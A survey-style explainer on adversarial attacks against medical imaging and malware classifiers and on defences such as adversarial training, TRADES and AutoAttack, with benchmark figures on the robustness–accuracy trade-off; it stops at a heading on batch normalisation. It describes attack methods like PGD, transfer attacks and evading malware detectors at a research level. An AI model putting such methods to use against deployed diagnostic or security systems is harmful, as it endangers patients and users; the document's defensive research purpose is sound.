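# Defending medical imaging and cybersecurity AI against adversarial inputs, and the cost in ordinary accuracy

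## Adversarial examples, the main defences and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, while its true label stays the same. For example, an altered chest X-ray still shows a collapsed lung, and altered malware still steals passwords. The problem is older than deep learning. According to a guide to attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers demonstrated it on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks.

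Classifiers now analyse medical scans, sort email attachments, flag malicious programs and monitor network traffic, and in each setting somebody can profit from a wrong answer. Engineers can harden a model against deliberately altered inputs, but a hardened model often makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs than a standard model, which is trained without any defence. This matters because nearly all the inputs that a hospital or mail server receives are unaltered.

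Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to separate chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) from X-rays with no finding. It classified 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly. They then altered each test image by at most 0.02 per pixel, which is too little for a person to notice (roughly 5 brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Accuracy fell to 0%. The model's average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, so its confidence scores could not be used to spot the errors.

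Cylance's machine-learning malware detector is a well-known case of a system that altered malicious files could evade. According to NIST, researchers found a universal evasion against it, meaning one kind of alteration that works across many files without being tailored to each. NIST lists the case among researchers' demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

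Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example as an altered input $x+\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,\, x+\delta) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $d$ measures distance, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the defender assumes the attacker will make. For images, the usual distance is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8/255 allows each pixel's brightness to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. A common alternative, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. For files, the budget might be a number of bytes.

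Epsilon is an assumed limit that a real attacker may exceed, but it has a maximum useful value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can recover the label.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute which small changes would do the most damage. Few real attackers have that access, but researchers use white-box attacks to test defences in the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need the real model's parameters. They train a substitute model, prepare adversarial examples against it and submit them to the real one. This often works because separately trained models tend to learn similar boundaries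 between classes. Keeping the parameters secret gave only limited protection when Finlayson and colleagues ran a transfer attack using an independently trained network of the same architecture. Accuracy on chest X-rays still fell to 15.1%, and accuracy on images of skin lesions fell from 87.6% to 37.9%.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. This knowledge matters most when the defence is separate from the classifier, such as a filter in front of it, because an attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier can still fail by ignoring the filter. Many published defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them against weak attacks. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got around 13 defences with attacks adapted to each.

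Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An input that the classifier gets wrong before any attack counts as an error in both measures.

### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and generates new ones throughout training. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst change within the budget:

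$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The inner maximization searches the allowed changes $\delta$ to a training image for the one that raises the loss most, which is the same problem an attacker solves. The outer minimization adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $W$, the loss on these worst-case images, averaged over the data (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average). This is ordinary training with altered images in place of the originals. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the resulting images.

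Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point within the budget, PGD repeatedly moves each pixel a small distance in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone over the limit. PGD is also used as an attack to test finished models. To check whether it could stand in for the true worst case, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests but does not prove that much worse examples are hard to find by following gradients.

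A weaker inner step does not make a network resistant to strong attacks. Networks trained on a one-step shortcut, with a large budget, learned to handle the narrow range of examples the shortcut produces but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task well when trained on unaltered images.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the large hardened network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3% with a budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% under white-box PGD with 20 steps and 64.2% under a transfer attack from a separately trained copy. The same architecture with standard training reached 95.2% on clean images, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points, perhaps because a robust model can't rely on predictive patterns that are easy to disturb. Hardening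 a network also takes several times as much computation as standard training, since each update here required seven PGD steps first.

### AutoAttack

A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, which makes the defence look better than it is. Even PGD can fail this way. Croce and Hein (2020) describe one cause in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a model's raw output scores are very large, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow. In their test, dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

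AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. A model counts as robust on an input only if all four attacks fail.

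Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. One network with a clean accuracy of 93.5% scored 89.5% under the PGD version with the ordinary loss and 0% under the other PGD version. Adversarial training held up better. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from the reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

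AutoAttack has since become the usual test for image defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it, covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test. Its attacks are fixed, so a defence with an unusual component, such as a filter that blocks gradients, must also be tested with an adaptive attack built for that component.

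### Other defences

Input preprocessing transforms an input before it reaches the model, to remove or disrupt an attacker's changes. Image compression is a simple form. Purification is more ambitious and uses a denoiser or generative model to reconstruct a clean version of the input. The classifier needs no retraining, which suits a hospital that has bought a finished product. Dong and colleagues note a drawback that is worse in medicine than elsewhere. The region that decides a diagnosis often covers only a few pixels, so a filter that removes the attacker's changes may also remove the lesion.

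Detection and rejection adds a second classifier, which labels each input as genuine or altered. The system rejects suspicious inputs or passes them to a person. A detector can therefore withhold a wrong diagnosis for an attacked scan, but it cannot supply the right one. NIST considers detection as difficult as building a defence that classifies such inputs correctly, and mentions a study whose attacks bypassed ten detectors. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, explain that this is possible because an adaptive attacker can search for changes that fool the detector and the original classifier at once. They add that monitoring tools raise many false alarms because they do not reliably distinguish subtle attacks from drift, the ordinary change over time in the data a deployed model receives.

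Certified smoothing, also called randomised smoothing, runs the model on many copies of an input with random noise added to each and returns the most frequent answer. If enough of the answers agree, one can prove that no change to the input within a certain distance would alter the result, and this proof is called a certificate. Only some test inputs get a certificate, and it covers only the stated kind of change, which for images is typically one within a small $\ell_2$ distance. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate. The method is slow. Tekeste and colleagues estimate that one prediction takes hundreds of runs of the model.

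NIST names three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Its list does not include preprocessing or detection. Formal verification uses logic to analyse a network's behaviour, but it scales poorly to large networks.

### Pixels and programs

Most of this theory was developed for images, and it fits medical scans fairly well. An attacker can change each pixel independently, but the theory limits the changes to small ones because a doctor may look at the scan and must not notice them. However, human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Finlayson and colleagues observe that even specialist radiologists disagree about well-defined readings, so a reviewer would have little reason to object if an attacker altered only borderline scans. The attackers they describe are mostly insiders with a financial motive, such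 as a clinic whose insurer pays only if an algorithm confirms the diagnosis. These cases were hypothetical when the paper was written.

Attacks on software face different constraints from attacks on images. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a detector computes from them. An attacker can work out an ideal change to the numbers and then find that no working program produces it. The features are also often discrete, a constraint that *StratDef* (2022), a paper on defending malware detectors, also stresses. For example, a feature may record only whether a program calls a particular system function, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount.

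Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a realistic attack:

- The attacker can use only the transformations that are available, which may mean adding code but not removing it.
- The program has to keep its behaviour.
- It has to look plausible to an analyst who opens it.
- The changes have to survive routine preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

None of these requirements limits the size of the change. Plausibility comes closest, but an analyst judges whether a file looks like a believable program, usually without having seen the original. An attacker can therefore add a lot of material as long as the program still runs. A small pixel-style budget describes this attacker poorly, because it rules out large additions that are easy to make and allows tiny numerical changes that no real program could produce. Working with a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps,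 Pierazzi and colleagues produced altered malware that evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and its hardened version, usually within minutes per app.

Altered feature lists are much easier to generate than altered programs that still run, but it is unclear whether training on the former protects against the latter. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tests this on Windows malware, among other tasks.

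Some real attackers do not use optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Reading the numbers

A diagnostic model or malware detector normally produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of diseased or malicious inputs that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of healthy or harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In security, the false positive rate often determines whether a detector is usable, because harmless files are so common. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless files produce 10,000 false alarms.

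AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. The chest X-ray model of Finlayson and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.937 on unaltered images and 0.000 under the white-box attack, so practically every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one.

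One of their control experiments shows why accuracy alone can mislead. They pasted patches made from ordinary X-rays onto the test images. Accuracy hardly changed, at 92.1%, but AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance. Both figures are possible only if one class far outnumbers the other, so that a model can achieve high accuracy by predicting the more common class nearly every time.

Robust accuracy must be interpreted with even more care, because each figure applies to only one perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues used a set of 1,200 eye photographs to train a standard and a hardened model to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and attacked both with white-box PGD.

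| Budget per pixel | Standard model, accuracy | Hardened model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 71.3% | 58.8% |
| 1/255 | 21.3% | 57.5% |
| 2/255 | 8.8% | 55.8% |
| 4/255 | 1.7% | 52.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 43.3% |

Under attack, the hardened model's accuracy falls by about one point at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and by more than 15 points at 8/255, and a paper could truthfully report either result. Its clean accuracy is 58.8%, which is poor for a choice between two answers and 12.5 points below the standard model's. Measured robustness also depends on the attack used. At 1/255, the standard model's accuracy was 47.1% under a one-step attack, 21.3% under PGD and 12.8% under AutoAttack.

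Comparing figures across budgets can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 48.0% for a defence called JEM-10 at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, JEM-10's accuracy was 9.9%, while that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 44.0%. Comparing the 48.0% with the 44.0% would therefore wrongly put JEM-10 ahead. Different kinds of budget have no common scale. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 cannot simply be ranked against 8/255 per pixel, and neither converts into 10 bytes per file.

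Some papers report an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Researchers often attack only the inputs that the model classified correctly, so subtracting this rate from 100% overstates robust accuracy. For example, a model with a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack success rate of 50% on those inputs has a robust accuracy of 40% rather than 50%.

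## Why robustness can cost accuracy: evidence from standard image benchmarks

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues hardened against adversarial inputs lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about what causes such losses. No training method can avoid a loss that comes from the nature of the data, but better methods or more images should reduce one that comes from current training methods or a shortage of training images. Each side has a proof, and the two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data.

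### A dataset where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a small classification problem in which robustness must cost accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

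When $p = 0.95$, the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $\eta = 0.02$, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time.

Together the weak features are very informative. Averaging $d = 10{,}000$ of them divides the noise by 100, the square root of 10,000, so the average has mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation 0.01. The mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A model trained for clean accuracy will rely on the weak features because together they predict the label more accurately than the strong one.

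An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can move the mean of each weak feature from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$, which lowers the accuracy of the average to 2.3%. The strong feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.04 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. In this problem, the robust classifier is 2.7 points less accurate than the average on clean data.

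A cleverer combination of the features can't escape the trade-off. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every possible classifier: if its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker whose budget is at least $2\eta$ per feature. For $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature achieves by itself.

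The multiplier comes from two kinds of input that the classifier cannot tell apart. After the attack, an input labelled $+1$ has weak features that look exactly like those of a $-1$ input, while its strong feature is usually still $+1$. It therefore looks the same as an unaltered $-1$ input whose strong feature is wrong. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of the clean data, and a very accurate classifier has to get them right by relying on the weak features instead of the strong one. That decision misclassifies the attacked lookalikes, which make up 95% of the attacked data. Each point of clean accuracy gained this way lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

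The proof assumes an imperfect strong feature, weak features with independent bell-curve noise, and an attacker who can shift all the weak features at once by at least $2\eta$. The limit applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution, so it isn't caused by a shortage of data. The proof gives no limit for smaller shifts, and it doesn't establish whether photographs resemble the invented data.

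There is some evidence that standard classifiers gain accuracy from features that make them less robust. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to features that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored features below a certain correlation. The researchers also produced a robust classifier with ordinary training by using only the well-correlated features. As they added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Ilyas and colleagues with the broader version of this explanation, in which image classifiers use features that are predictive but easy to disturb. Tests on medical data are needed to show how far accurate diagnosis depends on such features.

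### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right when they are unaltered, but that a change within the budget can push across the boundary between two classes.

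This equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't imply that one part must rise when the other falls. But it lets us separate a defence's effect on natural error from its effect on boundary error. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with the network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Natural error was 2.4 points higher with Zhang's method (15.1% against 12.7%), and boundary error was 12 points lower (28.3% against 40.3%).

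Their method is called TRADES, and it turns the two parts into two terms of a training loss:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big) \right]$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. Plain adversarial training has no such separate term. The second term compares the model's output on the unaltered image with its output on the worst altered version, which pushes the class boundary away from the data. Implementations usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (*SORA*, 2026). The second term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

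The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The more robust a model already is, the more clean accuracy it loses for each further point of robust accuracy. Raising the training weight on robustness from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and removes 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and removes 2.1. A defence's designers therefore choose a trade-off between the two, and many papers report only the one they chose. The usual weight for CIFAR-10 is 6, towards the end of the range where extra robustness sacrifices the most clean accuracy. The trade-off also depends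 on the task. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to classify.

Zhang and colleagues give their own example in which robustness unavoidably reduces ordinary accuracy. Inputs lie along a line divided into stripes with alternating labels, and each stripe is as wide as the largest change an attacker may make. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, attacked or not, and no classifier has better robust accuracy. The example works only because the classes touch, so an allowed change can move an input to a point where the other label is correct.

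### Are real image classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes touch in four image datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection). For every image, they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. They excluded a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

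| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget | Training distance as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

In each dataset, the classes are at least three times the usual budget apart. Twice the budget is enough for a classifier that is both accurate and robust to exist. Suppose any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, and label each input by the class it is closest to. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from all the others, so the label stays correct. Yang and colleagues write this rule as

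$$f(x)_i = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}\big(x,\, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f(x)_i,$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all inputs in class $i$. The scores $f$ change slowly as the input changes, by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this property Lipschitz continuity, and Yang and colleagues argue that training should aim for it.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. Their invented problem draws inputs from bell curves, which have infinite tails, so inputs of either label can appear anywhere and no gap separates the classes. Both theorems are correct, and the dispute is about which one describes photographs. At the usual budgets, the measurements support Yang and colleagues, at least for these four datasets.

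However, the theorem of Yang and colleagues proves only that a suitable classifier exists. That classifier uses the distance to every possible image of a class, and a training set contains only a sample of them. The separation test is also easy to pass with this measure of distance, because two photographs count as 0.2 apart if one pixel differs by that much. Passing the test rules out overlapping classes as the cause of the loss, but does not show that a network can learn the classifier from the available images. Computation may also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a problem constructed by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding an accurate and robust classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

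They also warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. Medical images are an obvious worry because a disease that develops gradually produces borderline cases, and two doctors may label nearly identical scans differently. Anyone relying on this argument would first have to measure how far apart differently labeled images are in each medical dataset.

### What training fails to learn

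If a better classifier exists, something in training must prevent networks from finding it. Yang and colleagues looked for the problem by comparing accuracy on training and test images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of training images when they were clean and 93.5% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%, while a standard network reached 93.8% on clean test images. Much of the adversarially trained network's accuracy and robustness therefore did not carry over to new images.

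Adding dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, improved the results. On SVHN, with a TRADES weight of 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both improved, the original network can't have been at an unavoidable limit. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 86.4%, which left the hardened network more than 7 points behind the standard one.

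More training data is another remedy. In a 2018 result that both sides cite, Schmidt and colleagues constructed a problem in which a model needs more examples to learn to be robust than to learn to be accurate. Results on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard fit this explanation. One research group trained the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, with and without additional images. The model reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 57.1% robust accuracy without them, and 91.1% and 65.9% with them. A later group trained this architecture on 50 million synthetic images and reached 93.3% and 70.7%.

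These gains don't prove that data alone would close the gap, because standard models also improve with more data. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST. In that situation, it helps the model get more out of limited data. As they added examples, the standard model overtook the adversarially trained one. A fair test would give both models the same extra images, but the leaderboard figures don't come from such a test.

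### How large the cost is in practice

Papers on defences usually report the hardened model's clean accuracy but not that of an equivalent standard model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two for 186 hardened models from RobustBench. The models fall into four tracks, each defined by a dataset and a budget. The datasets include CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the full ImageNet task, which has 1,000.

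Bunzel takes some baselines from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results: the best standard model, the median, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models trained on extra data. Another baseline is the best standard model available in the year the hardened model appeared. The architecture-matched baseline is the published accuracy of the same network design after standard training, and it comes closest to isolating the effect of the defence. The table gives mean gaps in percentage points of clean accuracy.

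| Track | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Architecture-matched gap | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 of 98 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 of 20) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 of 38) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 of 30) |

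Comparing a hardened model with the best standard model overstates how much hardening reduces accuracy, because the best models often have newer designs and far more training data. The best standard model reached 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas a standard ResNet-50 scores about 76.5%. Comparisons between models with the same architecture are more useful, but they also have problems.

For about half the models, nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel substituted a related one. On CIFAR-100, he seems to have mistakenly used a baseline from CIFAR-10, a much easier task. He puts the top model in the CIFAR-100 track, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its substitute baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same figure he uses for the substitute network on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, a network from the same family, has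 a published CIFAR-100 accuracy of only 80.75%. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

Even when a hardened model and a standard model share an architecture, their training recipes differ. Bunzel puts the standard accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 96.0%, but RobustBench lists a standard model of the same architecture at 94.8%. One hardened WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.4%, which is 3.6 points below the first figure and 2.3 below the second. That model also trained on 20 million synthetic images, which the older published baselines did not have. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used the standard networks' original training recipes and left out later, improved ones. The extra images and the older recipes both favour the hardened models, so they tend to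 make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

The exceptions also need caution, because neither is good evidence that hardening did not reduce accuracy. Bunzel reports two cases in which a hardened model beat its matched baseline, by 0.40 points on the $\ell_2$ track and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The $\ell_2$ case depends on a substitute architecture with 95.34% accuracy, and none of the nine exact matches on that track beats its baseline. Bunzel's count of two is also too low by his own method, since Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list three $\ell_2$ models above 95.34% in *RobustBench*, with clean accuracies of 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%. The ImageNet case is an exact match, but its baseline used an old training recipe.

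An average over a leaderboard also mixes very different models. The CIFAR-10 track at 8/255 includes four models with robust accuracy below 2%, and a small network with provable guarantees whose clean accuracy is only 44.7%. The average also combines models from different years. The mean clean accuracy of hardened ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year covered. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, exact-match gaps range from 2.2 to 15.8 points, so someone choosing a defence should compare the specific model with a standard version trained on the same data. Some of Bunzel's figure captions also contradict his tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any hardened CIFAR-10 model, but the mean in his tables is 87.5%.

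Despite these flaws, the main finding holds up. Hardening usually lowers clean accuracy by several points, and the drop is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget. The drop is smaller on the $\ell_2$ track, which is consistent with that track's weaker attacks.

### Combining a standard and a hardened model

A defence may preserve clean accuracy because it doesn't work. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a robust accuracy of 0.3%. Any claim to have reduced the loss of accuracy therefore depends on testing the defence against a strong attack.

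Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, leave both models as they are and combine their answers. Each model gives a probability for every class, and the mixed classifier takes a weighted average:

$$(1-\alpha)\; p_{\text{standard}}(x) + \alpha\; p_{\text{hardened}}(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha \le 1$$

The method relies on hardened models tending to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard models under attack are often wrong with near-total confidence, so Bai and colleagues ignore the standard model's confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1. The hardened model then overrules the standard model only if its probability for its own chosen class exceeds its probability for the standard model's class by a wide enough margin. With $\alpha = 0.6$, for example, the margin must be more than 2/3.

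On a clean image that is difficult for the hardened model, that model's margin is small, so the more accurate standard model determines the combined prediction. On an attacked image, the standard model's prediction is probably wrong, but the hardened model's prediction can override it if it is correct and confident. To make this happen more often, Bai and colleagues transform the hardened model's scores with a function that widens the difference between confident and unconfident predictions. The function has three adjustable parameters, and neither network needs retraining.

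On CIFAR-100, the mixture of a standard and a hardened network gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single hardened model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list it at 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust. The trade is less favourable on CIFAR-10, where the mixture has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, compared with 93.7% and 73.7% for the leading single network. Bai and colleagues tested it with attacks adapted to the mixture, which makes the robust figures more credible than a plain AutoAttack score. The method reduces the loss of accuracy a user sees, but it doesn't make the hardened network itself more accurate, and every prediction requires running two large networks. Some of the clean accuracy also comes from the standard model's own strengths. On ImageNet, for instance, the standard model could draw on a larger pretraining dataset.

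### MeanSparse and the newest attempts

MeanSparse also modifies a finished model. It adds an operation to a hardened network to remove small deviations of each internal feature from its average. Its developers reasoned that these deviations contribute little to accuracy but help an attacker. On CIFAR-10, it raised the leading network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, apparently a record, while lowering clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

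The gain disappeared under a better test. The new operation interferes with the gradients that AutoAttack follows, so evaluators used a smooth approximation of it to compute them. Robust accuracy fell to 73.1%, below that of the unmodified network. On a second CIFAR-10 network, an apparent gain of 1 point became a loss of 2.1 points under the same test. In Croce and colleagues' tables, the leading MeanSparse model is also 0.4 to 0.6 points below its unmodified counterpart on the other three tracks. Bunzel still names MeanSparse models as the most robust on all four tracks because he used the AutoAttack scores. That choice doesn't affect his clean-accuracy gaps.

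Most other work changes the training. MART gives misclassified examples a different weight, and several methods add unlabelled images. Dual batch normalisation, which researchers have tried on medical scans, keeps separate internal statistics for clean and attacked images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, from October 2026, still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also tries to reconcile accuracy and robustness during adversarial training.

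*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) aims to train a single model to withstand attacks of different strengths. Its training mixes clean examples with examples attacked at several strengths, and a setting controls how often the clean ones appear. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 94.2% accuracy on clean images, and 89.0% under attack at 1/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. Using clean examples more often raised clean accuracy to 94.6% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 46.6%. For the smaller ResNet-18, the same change improved both, from 92.1% to 92.8% on clean images and from 43.5% to 44.9% at 8/255. A model can therefore have some protection against small changes while staying close to a standard model's clean accuracy, but its accuracy at 8/255 remains well below the 67.3% that the same WideResNet architecture reaches under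 AutoAttack with the best-known training on synthetic images.

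## Chest X-rays, knee MRI and lung CT: separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Hardening a network usually lowers its clean accuracy on photographs by several points. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, argued that medical models can avoid this loss. They trained networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI and lung CT, and concluded that the hardened versions were as accurate as standard ones and more robust. This influential early claim depends on a change to the network's normalisation layers. The evidence for equal accuracy is fairly good, although the main test set was small, but there is much weaker evidence that the same model is also robust.

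### Batch normalisation

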